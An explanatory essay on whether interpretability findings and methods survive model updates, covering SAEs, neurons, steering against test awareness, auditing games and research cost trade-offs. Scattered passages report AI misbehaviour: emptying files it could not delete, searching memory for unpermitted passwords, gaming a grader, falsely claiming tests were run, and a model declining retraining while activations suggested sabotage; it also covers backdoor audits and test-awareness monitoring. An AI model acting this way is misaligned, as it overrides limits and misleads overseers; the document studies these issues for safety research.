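Developers change architectures occasionally, but they post-train almost every model they release. They usually start with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A 2024 study found that finetuning a model to keep track of objects mostly strengthened mechanisms it already had. Newer studies have followed circuits and features through several stages of training.

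The clearest case of a persisting mechanism is the one that often leads models to abandon a right answer when the user hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." A common explanation is that alignment training causes this, because human raters tend to prefer agreement. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) traced the behaviour to a few attention heads. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads to the activations they have when there is no hint reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

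The heads existed before alignment training. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights for these heads into the finished model, it followed hints about as often as before. Most base models also followed hints in plain text. They rarely did so in chat format, mainly because they could hardly answer questions in that format. Finetuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without hints was enough to make it follow hints in chat format too.

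Reinforcement learning then made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues took two models and, for each, swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. For the most direct kind of hint, the swap moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. A catalogue entry based on the base model would therefore identify the right heads but understate their importance in the finished model. It would also cover only part of the problem, because the circuit plays a modest role when models flatter users in free-form answers.

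A circuit can also become less important during pretraining. Li and Subramani studied the indirect-object task as OLMo-2-1B trained. For most of training, the circuit they found had a necessity score (how much accuracy the model loses without the circuit) of 50% to 70%. The score dropped to between 9% and 13% after the last stage of pretraining, which used 51 billion tokens of selected text and a falling learning rate. The model could still do the task, apparently because other components had become able to do it, but a claim that this circuit was essential would no longer have been true.

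### Training a model to reason

Reasoning training matters more for this question because it has produced some of the largest recent gains in capability. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared small Qwen models specialized in maths with versions trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. After this training, about two-thirds of the original circuit's attention heads and all of its MLPs were still active, along with many new heads. A catalogue of the original circuit's components would mostly still apply, but it would lack the new heads.

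Park and colleagues also rebuilt the circuit every 100 steps during their own training runs. With supervised finetuning, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. With reinforcement learning, a smaller set of heads kept changing as the reward rose and fell, so a catalogue of heads made halfway through that run could have been out of date by the end.

The evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is weak. Disabling some of them in the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem maths competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, disabling them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

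Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, reported that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised finetuning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The finetuned model's circuit included 52% of the heads in the original circuit, compared with 68% after further training with reinforcement learning. But these circuits are so large that they would overlap a lot by chance. The finetuned circuit contained 46% of all the heads in the model, so a random set of the same size would include about 46% of the original circuit, barely less than the 52% observed. Either finetuning reorganized nearly everything, or the circuit search picks rather different heads each time it runs. Running the search twice on the same model would help distinguish these explanations.

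An old circuit may still work even if it shares few connections with a newly found one. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked a fact-recall circuit in a one-billion-parameter Llama model during continued pretraining. Within the first pass through the data, many of the circuit's connections no longer appeared in newly found circuits. Yet the original set of connections performed best near the end of training. To check whether a finding still holds, researchers should test the old circuit in the new model as well as compare the two circuit diagrams.

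### Feature dictionaries after an update

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made a similar comparison with features. They trained two versions of the same base model on the same maths data, one by supervised finetuning and the other by reinforcement learning. They then used a crosscoder, which, like Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary, covers more than one model at once. For each feature, they calculated

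score = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

where ‖d_old‖ and ‖d_new‖ measure the size of the feature's direction in the base model and the trained one. A score of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, 1 means that only the trained model has it, and 0 means that only the base model does. Most features scored close to 0.5 after both kinds of training. Supervised finetuning also produced many features with scores near 1 and some near 0, while reinforcement learning produced few of either.

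Shi and colleagues then took questions that Qwen3-4B could answer only after reinforcement learning, and chose 50 features that were more active in the trained model on those questions. Setting these features to a high value in the base model corrected 21% to 38% of its wrong answers, depending on the test. This suggests that the base model already had much of what it needed. The true effect is probably smaller, because almost any disturbance will correct some answers when all of them start out wrong.

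Mislabeled features are another reason for caution. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many supposed reasoning features respond to words that often appear in reasoning, and stop responding when the same reasoning is paraphrased. Such a feature could persist through training even if the model's reasoning changed.

Some updates to a model hardly affect how well an existing SAE fits it. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google DeepMind's published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to a copy of the model with half its weights removed. With the better of two removal methods, the share of variation that the SAE failed to explain rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%.

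*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which two model families were trained on their own output for five generations. The original SAEs fitted each generation worse than the last, especially in the deeper layers. Training the SAEs a little more mostly restored their reconstructions. But in Pythia, the few most informative features no longer predicted properties of the text as well as before, although the full set did, which suggests that the information had spread across more features. A lab that checked only reconstruction error would miss this change and assume that its old feature labels still applied.

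### How far this evidence reaches

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many inherited their weights from the model they were compared with, which makes findings more likely to persist. Falcon-Mamba is the best counterexample, but its capabilities are roughly those of a transformer its size. Barez and colleagues still list whether findings transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

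None of these changes is known to match the jump in capability that worries people who expect a sharp left turn. Reasoning training comes closest, but researchers have tracked it in models far behind the frontier. Kong and colleagues could also compare circuits only on problems that both models could solve, about 20% of the Countdown set. This kind of comparison can show what happened to an old ability, but it doesn't work for a new one because there is no earlier circuit to compare.

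## Whether methods keep working on new models, and how anyone can tell

Researchers can usually get an old interpretability method to run on a new model, but the results can be false, or true but of no use to anyone. Researchers who bet on methods therefore have to show that the methods still give true and useful answers, just as those who bet on findings have to show that the findings recur.

### The record of sparse autoencoders

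Several groups have retrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one model after another, so the record is long enough to judge whether the method keeps working. In October 2023, Anthropic hoped to break a network into parts simple enough to understand, then use those parts to explain the behaviour of the whole. Individual neurons seemed to mix too many concepts, so it used features learned by an SAE instead. It had tried this only on a small one-layer model, and the method could easily have failed on larger ones.

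Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still worked when Anthropic trained them in 2024 on the medium-sized Claude model that its customers were then using. They found features for famous people, cities and countries. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. Some responded to both concrete and abstract forms of an idea, such as code with a security flaw and a general discussion of security flaws. The features could also cause the behaviour they represented.

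Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took up SAEs because they might offer a readable version of any activation, which would have made most other interpretability work easier. The team found that the method kept working when researchers scaled it up to frontier models. But if an SAE fails to explain 10% of the variation in a model's activations, the missing part could be noise, or it could include what a safety researcher is looking for.

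One of the team's tests compared probes that use SAE features with ordinary probes. An ordinary probe reads all the activations at some point in the model, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. If most of the harmful requests in those examples happened to be short, the probe might learn to detect short requests. A probe limited to a few SAE features should be less prone to this, because each feature is supposed to represent a real concept and a person can check which ones the probe uses. The team predicted that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar kinds of data. The prediction was mostly wrong, and the ordinary probes did better. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model.

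In March 2025 the team said it would put less effort into SAEs, though it still valued them for exploration and published the new set for Gemma 3 later that year. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, which helps most when nobody knows what is in the model.

Large dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds may share only about half their features, so a rerun can find different features even when the model hasn't changed. To tell whether a new model has reorganized its features, a researcher has to train at least two dictionaries on the same model and use their disagreement as a baseline. If those two match on 55% of features, and dictionaries from the old and new models match on 50%, there is little sign of reorganization.

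Even perfect agreement between dictionaries wouldn't show that their features mean anything, because SAEs also find neat-looking features in networks with random weights. The usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these features from ones a network has learned. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but a good average score is not enough to identify them.

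### Steering against test awareness

Dictionary features did no better than the simple direction for test awareness in the steering experiment where Lindsey's team raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%. That fits DeepMind's experience. Lindsey's team already knew which concept they wanted and could write prompts with and without it, so they didn't need dictionary features to find it.

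The 8% may be too high if the subtraction itself caused some of the bad behaviour, or too low because the subtraction removed only part of the model's test awareness.

In February 2026 Anthropic used activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It also repeated the steering experiment, and suppressing test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from app developers. One explanation is that the model would help with misuse more often with real users than in tests. Another is that test awareness is part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would help real users with misuse no more often than it does in tests. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

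The steering also reduced Opus 4.6's mentions of being tested much more than its unspoken awareness of being tested. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to show how a model behaves when it believes a situation is real. Someone who read only a new model's transcripts would see fewer mentions of tests and wrongly conclude that the steering had worked.

### What Anthropic reran during 2026

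The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how Anthropic tested the model, shows what it takes to rerun several methods on a frontier model. Anthropic trained a new SAE and a new assistant that describes activations in English. It then used the SAE to monitor the model during reinforcement learning for features related to concepts such as deception, cheating and distress. It flagged a transcript when one of these features was about as active as in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying cases.

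In one of these cases, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered this. The workaround succeeded, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions. A person skimming the transcript could have missed the problem. Anthropic later used the same kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7.

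In the April work, Anthropic also found a weakness in the method. A feature's effect on the model's behaviour often changed during post-training, so a label could stay accurate while a claim about what the feature does became false, even within the training of a single model. The researchers had trouble tracing increases in some bad behaviours to particular features, and a simple text search of the training data sometimes worked better.

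To measure test awareness, the researchers had the assistant describe activations from each turn of simulated conversations. They found signs of awareness in 7.6% of turns, usually unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. As a control, they ran the same check on about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic and found unspoken awareness in only seven, so the assistant doesn't report awareness indiscriminately. But ordinary coding contains little that suggests a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

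The researchers also trained a probe for test awareness, and its results correlated only weakly with the assistant's. Both methods ran without trouble on the new model, but they often disagreed about which turns showed awareness, and there were no known correct labels to check them against. The researchers were more confident in the cases that both methods flagged.

During reinforcement learning, an AI grader often scores the model's work. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a test of whether the model was thinking about the grader without mentioning it. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript, used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations, and had Claude check the descriptions for references to a grader.

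The descriptions suggested that grader awareness was common in some coding tasks and grew during training. Usually the model seemed only to assume that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to choose its actions to satisfy one. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases. The researchers also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs and couldn't. They suspect that the SAEs had no features for such a complex idea, or that the features' labels didn't identify it. Training the SAEs on more relevant text might help, but researchers can make that adjustment only once they know what they are missing.

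By November the procedure had changed again. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness was supposed to mean that the awareness had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These four figures can be compared with each other because they use the same scale, but not with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which came from a different procedure and counted turns instead of transcripts.

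The new scores don't measure how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, which the earlier steering experiments tried to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the latest card gives almost no estimate of this effect, or even of its direction. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, readers need to know whether it made the model behave better. A judge who reads descriptions of the model's activations can suggest an answer, but testing it requires changing the activations.

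In less than a year, one company applied methods of this kind to at least five releases and caught problems that would have been hard to see from the outside. This is good evidence for the bet on methods, but weaker evidence for any particular tool, because the tools and scoring kept changing. The company also built the models, developed many of the tools, and chose which examples to publish.

### If neurons were readable all along

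The argument over neurons in October and November 2026 raises the possibility that a method can run successfully for years on a mistaken assumption. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Results like this helped persuade researchers that they needed dictionaries. In his 2026 audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

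These figures can't be compared directly, because both the models and the tools improved in between. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on choices such as how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things grew outwards from one meaning during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might find the combination arbitrary.

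Shone and Dunlap address three observations that drove researchers away from neurons:

1. **A neuron often fires on unrelated inputs.** It usually contributes only one concept to the model's output at a time, though.
2. **The way a model represents a concept can change from layer to layer.** But the output of a neuron keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers.
3. **Facts seem to be spread over many neurons.** They found that it does usually take changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

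One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows how a standard method could mislead people about whether it keeps working on new models. The neuron promotes the name "John" in two almost unrelated contexts: text about the author of the fourth Gospel and text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Anyone who reran that labelling method on each new model would have made the same kind of mistake every time, and might have taken the consistency as a sign that the method still worked.

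Stronger evidence comes from using descriptions to make predictions. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. Using only a description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair at best. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Some neurons had several unrelated functions.

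Part of this neatness may come from the type of model. In a mixture-of-experts model like this one, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. inneratom-ai examined two other such models and found that an expert's neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to that expert. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective, so the sorting seems to explain much of the effect. No one has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and inneratom-ai has not tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

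If neurons are readable, some dictionary methods lose more of their justification than others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models store extra features in superposition in the residual stream, where saving space matters much more, but not in MLP neurons, because doing it everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, an SAE trained on the residual stream still has superposed features to separate. A transcoder is harder to justify, because it replaces MLP neurons that people might have been able to read directly.

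Using neurons would also make reruns take much less work, because neurons come with the model and need no training. Two researchers who study the same model are also always looking at the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons, choosing them by what made them fire and what they added to the output. The neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. As with SAEs, a simple trained classifier seems to be the better choice when labels are available.

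This saving depends on future models having similar MLPs. testingthewaters (2026), replying to the work on neurons in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the major labs knows whether the techniques apply to the labs' private architectures, but thinks at least some of the work should carry over, perhaps until developers adopt fully recurrent models.

The disagreement is a problem for the bet on methods whichever side is right. SAEs reconstructed activations well and produced features people could name, but these usual results didn't show whether a dictionary was necessary. Retraining SAEs on the next model couldn't have shown this either. Cammarata found his main evidence by returning to a circuit in InceptionV1 and checking what the later neurons did with its output.

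### Checking a method against known answers

A method can give false explanations without producing an error message or a bad score. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Researchers can check a method in several ways, each of which relies on earlier findings.

Researchers can test a method on a circuit they already understand. For example, a new technique for finding circuits should find the name movers in GPT-2 Small. A check like this exposed the problem with using transcoders to study addition. Without the earlier evidence that models use trigonometry to add, researchers might have accepted the transcoders' lookup table as a discovery.

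The known circuit may be wrong, though. Wang and colleagues' circuit was incomplete, and later work found that over half of the connections in an ordinary circuit for that task could be removed without loss of accuracy. A new method that correctly left them out would seem to have missed part of the circuit. Researchers can avoid this by setting a network's weights by hand, or by translating a short program into weights, so that they know exactly how the network works. But a network built this way may lack the leftover parts and backup mechanisms that make trained networks difficult to study, so a method could pass the test and still fail on a real model.

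In an auditing game, one group plants a goal or habit in a model and another looks for it, so the findings can be checked against a known answer. In a 2025 game, three of the four teams found the goal, and the team that failed could only talk to the model. But the successful teams also had the training data, so interpretability may not explain the difference. In another version of the game, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours such as backdoors, where a particular trigger makes a model misbehave.

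Shone and Dunlap also used their method to test unlearning, another safety technique. Most of the unlearning methods they tried lowered a model's scores on questions about hacking but appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who relied on the scores would have thought the model was safer than it was.

Success in an auditing game shows that a method can find the sort of thing people know how to plant. A goal added in a short burst of finetuning may be easier to find than one that developed gradually over months of training. Investigators in these games can also draw on earlier findings that they wouldn't have in a real investigation. The researchers who used a natural language autoencoder to find Claude Haiku 3.5's hidden goal, for example, already knew which layer to examine.

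When researchers have no answer key, they can make a prediction and test it by intervening. The descriptions of Mythos 5 suggested that awareness of a grader influenced how the model presented its work, so Anthropic subtracted directions for grader awareness. The model then became less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its rewards also fell. As a control, the researchers used an unrelated direction, taken from the difference between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

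This is much better evidence than the descriptions alone, but it doesn't explain all of the behaviour. When the researchers rewrote the training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became less common although grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also have encouraged them.

Interventions can also mislead. While Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for passwords it had no permission to use, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic expected the feature to promote this behaviour, and suppressing it made the model return to ordinary methods. But strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model then treated the search as dangerous and refused to continue. The researchers think the feature represents both the risky action and the sense that it is bad, so its effect depends on how active it is.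 If they had only strengthened the feature, they might have concluded that it prevented risky behaviour.

Backup mechanisms can make an important component look unimportant when researchers remove it to test its role. In GPT-2 Small, for example, other heads take over when the name mover heads are removed. People who work only on methods will still need some well-studied circuits to learn about such problems.

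### When assistants report things that aren't there

Methods that use an assistant to describe activations in English are the hardest to check, because wrong descriptions read as fluently as correct ones. For example, in a simulated conversation, an AI investigator led Mythos 5 through a ritual for "releasing" its safety training, then asked whether it would agree to retraining that would prevent it from doing this again. Mythos 5 calmly declined and said it would not resist or sabotage anything. Descriptions of its activations at that moment mentioned "weighing sabotage" and resisting an "unjust shutdown".

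These descriptions could reveal something the model was concealing, or the assistant might have picked up that the conversation was about autonomy and unwanted retraining and filled in the rest from stories about rebellious machines. Anthropic warns against confidently treating the descriptions as the model's own view, because assistants of this kind are known to make things up. It also found no serious resistance or sabotage in the model's behaviour. The descriptions may still indicate some gap between what the model said and its internal reaction, but nobody can currently say how large that gap is.

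Even a rare error becomes a problem when an assistant reads a lot of text. Suppose it wrongly mentions sabotage for one token in 1,000, and researchers check 50 tokens in each transcript, as they did for grader awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mention is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

About 490 out of 10,000 transcripts would contain a false alarm. If ten transcripts contained real thoughts of sabotage and the assistant caught all of them, only about 2% of the flagged transcripts would be real cases.

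One reply from researchers is to trust recurring claims more than single ones, as Anthropic also did for Mythos Preview. That should filter out most random errors. It helps less with errors that come from the topic, because every position in the conversation about retraining shares that topic, and the assistant could make the same wrong guess at each one.

A different method gives better protection. For Mythos 5, Anthropic built probes from pairs of prompts, such as one saying that the assistant is writing code and another adding that it will be graded. The probes gave higher readings on the transcripts in which the language autoencoder had found grader awareness, and they can't invent a story because they don't write text. The steering experiment mattered because both methods could still respond to something else the transcripts have in common, such as looking like a training exercise, even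 if the model wasn't thinking about a grader.

Another reply is that an unreliable assistant can still be useful. The mentions of Russian in the descriptions of Opus 4.6, for example, led researchers to faulty training data. If the suggestion had been wrong, they would have lost only the time they spent searching. Such an assistant can help find problems but can't rule them out, because one that often makes up details may also miss real problems.

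AI agents can also make mistakes when they run the experiments meant to catch an assistant's errors. An Anthropic document lists an investigation of a steering direction among its examples of how staff use Mythos 5. It also describes cases in which Claude said it had tested its work end to end when it hadn't, and in which it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security issue. An agent that did this in interpretability research could report that an intervention had confirmed an explanation when it had never run the intervention. Researchers can guard against this by requiring agents to save the code and raw output of every experiment, then rerunning a random sample themselves.

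## How to divide effort when reorganization is uncertain

An interpretability team has to plan its work before it knows whether the next model will be reorganized. Some simple arithmetic can help. Suppose the team wants *k* findings about each of *n* successive models, such as which heads carry out induction. It could establish the findings by hand on the first model and keep whatever still holds, at an expected cost of

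catalogue = kF[1 + (n − 1)(1 − q)]

F is the effort needed to produce one finding by hand, and q is the chance that a finding still holds for each new model. The team spends F once on every finding, and again each time a finding no longer holds.

Or it could develop a method and rerun it on every model, at an expected cost of

method = D[1 + (n − 1)(1 − p)] + nkr

D is the effort needed to develop the method, p is the chance that the method still works on each new model, and r is the effort needed to rerun it for one finding. The team spends D at the start and again each time the method fails, and it spends effort on reruns for every model, including the first.

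As an illustration, let F be 10 researcher-weeks, D 30 and r 1, with six models in all, about a year of releases at Anthropic's recent pace. At the break-even value of q, both approaches take the same number of researcher-weeks. Above it, the catalogue takes fewer.

| Findings needed | Chance the method survives (p) | Cost of the method, in weeks | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.18 |
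| 5 | 0.9 | 75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 135 | 0.66 |

A team that needs only one finding should probably work by hand. Even starting again on all six models would take only 60 weeks, so the method saves time only when findings almost never survive.

With five findings, the method still has to be developed only once. It takes 75 weeks in total, while the catalogue takes between 50 weeks, if every finding survives, and 300, if none does. The catalogue takes less time only if more than 90% of findings survive each release. With 12 or more findings, the method takes less time even if every finding survives, because running it takes a tenth of the work on the first model too.

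If the method has only an even chance of surviving each release, the team should expect to develop it three and a half times on average, instead of one and a half. This strengthens the case for the catalogue, but not enough if findings are just as fragile. With q also at 0.5, the catalogue would take 175 weeks and the method 135.

In this example, the number of findings a team needs matters more than how reliable its method is. The kind of finding also matters, because individual neurons have recurred across seeds too rarely to reach any of these break-even points, while broad procedures recur much more often. But nobody can derive a value of q for future releases from these studies of recurrence.

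### What the arithmetic leaves out

The team can't tell which findings have survived without checking them. If each check takes a week, checking five findings on five new models adds 25 weeks to the catalogue, and the break-even q rises from 0.90 to 1, so the catalogue matches the method only if no finding ever fails. The method needs checking too, but one set of tests can cover all five findings. If those tests took five weeks for each new model, they would also add 25 weeks to the method, and the break-even would return to 0.90. Judging by published costs, the computing power for reruns matters less, unless the team wants to cover a whole frontier model.

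The formulas count only weeks of work, not the harm from trusting a false finding. They also treat the survival of findings and methods separately, although one reorganization could destroy both. If a new model stopped representing concepts as directions, for example, a sparse autoencoder and the features it had found would fail together. Suppose p and q are both 0.9. The probability that a given finding and the method both fail at a particular release is 1% if failures are independent, and 10% if the same changes always cause both. Over five new models, the chance of at least one such joint failure is about 5% if failures are independent and 41% if they always coincide. Each approach takes the same average amount of work either way, but when failures coincide, a team that keeps a catalogue in case its method fails is much less protected than it thinks. A backup that relies on different assumptions,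 such as a simple test of behaviour, would protect it better.

Findings can also improve methods. Suppose the team spends 50 weeks studying five circuits by hand, then uses them to test its method. If this raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected time for the method falls from 135 weeks to 75. That saves 60 weeks, more than the 50 spent on the circuits, even if none of them exists in the next model. The size of the improvement is made up, but the example shows why a team that bets entirely on methods might still want to do some careful work by hand.

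Another omission is that some findings are worth more than others. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that an explanation is useful for safety only if it accounts for a very large share of a model's performance. He measured performance against a baseline that predicts text from simple word frequencies. By his estimate, an explanation that accounts for less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over that baseline describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could be right about nearly everything GPT-4 does and still miss whatever makes it more dangerous than GPT-3.5.

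Neel Nanda, also in the dialogue, found this point compelling but thought the important differences between the two models were probably concentrated in a few places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 doesn't. If so, a finding about one of those places could be valuable even though it explains little of the total. Either way, a high q is less reassuring than it looks, because the surviving findings may mostly be about old abilities.

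### Timelines, exploration and a mixed portfolio

People who expect dangerous AI soon should plan for fewer models. In the example, a team that needs one finding on four models or fewer should work by hand, even if no findings survive from one model to the next. But a team that needs five findings should develop the method even for a single model, because that takes 35 weeks and working by hand takes 50. The better bet on a short timeline therefore depends on how many findings the team needs.

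Timelines also affect p and q. If dangerous AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's models, as Nanda's team argues, so both findings and methods have a better chance of lasting. A later and bigger change would favour the general principles that Leo Gao wants. Suppose a principle took 60 weeks to establish and then answered one question about every later model. Over six models the method would be faster, at 51 weeks, but from the ninth model on the principle would take less time in total. Long timelines therefore favour work on principles, provided that someone can find a principle that answers the question without a fresh study of each model. Superposition, the best-known candidate, doesn't remove the need for those studies.

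Nanda's team describes the choice between directed and curiosity-driven work as a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A researcher may spend months on a difficult idea that never works, and it is hard to tell which ideas deserve that much persistence. This is why the team sets a two-week limit. After two weeks, researchers can continue or try another approach to the same problem, but they should choose deliberately. The team accepts that some work, such as developing new architectures, needs longer.

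The same reasoning applies to choosing between a catalogue and a method. Suppose a team that needs five findings thinks two futures are equally likely. In one, models hardly change inside and q is 0.98. In the other, they reorganize often and q is 0.4. The catalogue would take 55 weeks in the stable future and 200 in the other, while the method would take 75 in both if p stayed at 0.9. Without more information, the team should choose the method. If it knew the future would be stable, it would choose the catalogue and save 20 weeks. Because the stable future has a 50% chance, knowing for certain which future to expect would save an average of ten weeks. A quick test of a few known findings on the newest model would take much less time than that, although it might not settle the question.

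Greenblatt gave a reason to fund several approaches at once. He doubted that reverse-engineering would solve the main safety problems, but called it "a reasonable bet to put some resources in" because it is hard to be confident that a new field won't work. He compared this to industrial policy, in which a government subsidizes an industry that can't yet compete. The subsidy makes sense only if someone eventually checks whether the industry has become competitive, so he wanted researchers to compare their results with those of simpler methods. He didn't think every researcher needed a plan for making their work useful, as long as some people in the field had one.

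Nanda's team, on the other side of the debate, similarly wants reverse-engineering to be one bet among many. These arguments are about how a whole field should divide its effort. A small team may do better to specialize and let other groups cover the rest, especially if too many people in the field already work on one of the bets.

### When agents do the research

If AI agents cut the time for every task in the example to a tenth, the break-even points would stay the same, but choosing wrongly would matter much less. Rebuilding five findings from nothing on all six models would take 30 weeks instead of 300. The team could then build a new catalogue for every release, and it would matter little whether the old one had survived.

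Someone would still have to check the results. If a person needs a week to check each finding on each model, checking takes another 30 weeks, or half the total. If agents cut the time needed to produce findings to a hundredth, checking would take about 91% of the total.

A 2025 forecast predicted with 66% confidence that between 2027 and 2030 AI would automate open-ended interpretability research, including inventing new kinds of methods. It assumed that this would require AI systems that could do tasks that take a person 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of the tasks AI could do would double every 100 to 250 days.

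The forecast depended on checking progress automatically. One agent would invent an interpretability method, and another would apply it to tasks the first had never seen, such as predicting how widely a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) will work. The inventor would earn a reward if its method helped the other agent do better or use less computing power. According to the forecast, an AI judge should not decide the reward, because training would exploit the judge's mistakes. This setup only works for tasks that a computer can score reliably, which is a serious limitation for safety because nobody has a reliable automatic test for whether a model is scheming.

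Later measurements fit the forecast fairly well. In early 2026, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the best model METR had measured succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person around five hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original measurements. At that rate, AI would reach tasks of 40 hours in early 2027 and 1,000 hours in mid-2028, in the early part of the forecast range.

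Data from real research work suggest a later date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents thus had a higher success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the length of task they can complete starts at about three hours and doubles every six months, it will reach 40 hours in the second half of 2028 and 1,000 hours around the end of 2030. Both extrapolations are rough, but together they cover most of the forecast's range.

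Difficulty measuring success may be a bigger obstacle for agents than task length, though. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Their task was to make a training script run faster, so success was easy to measure. Agents do worse on tasks without such a clear measure. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), included a task in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. In another experiment, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all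 the engineering unaided but made little progress on the questions.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) found a similar gap in interpretability. It gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find the feature that best represented it in a dictionary of 131,072 SAE features for Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote test sentences, looked at which features were active, and submitted one feature. The best agent's features distinguished the concept from similar ones almost as well as features chosen by experts (92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9). But when the features were used for steering, the best agent scored only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' choices. Claude Opus 5 wrote a good test for Portuguese but then chose a feature that was more active on English. Models with more general ability tended to score higher, so the strongest models released since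 then would probably do better.

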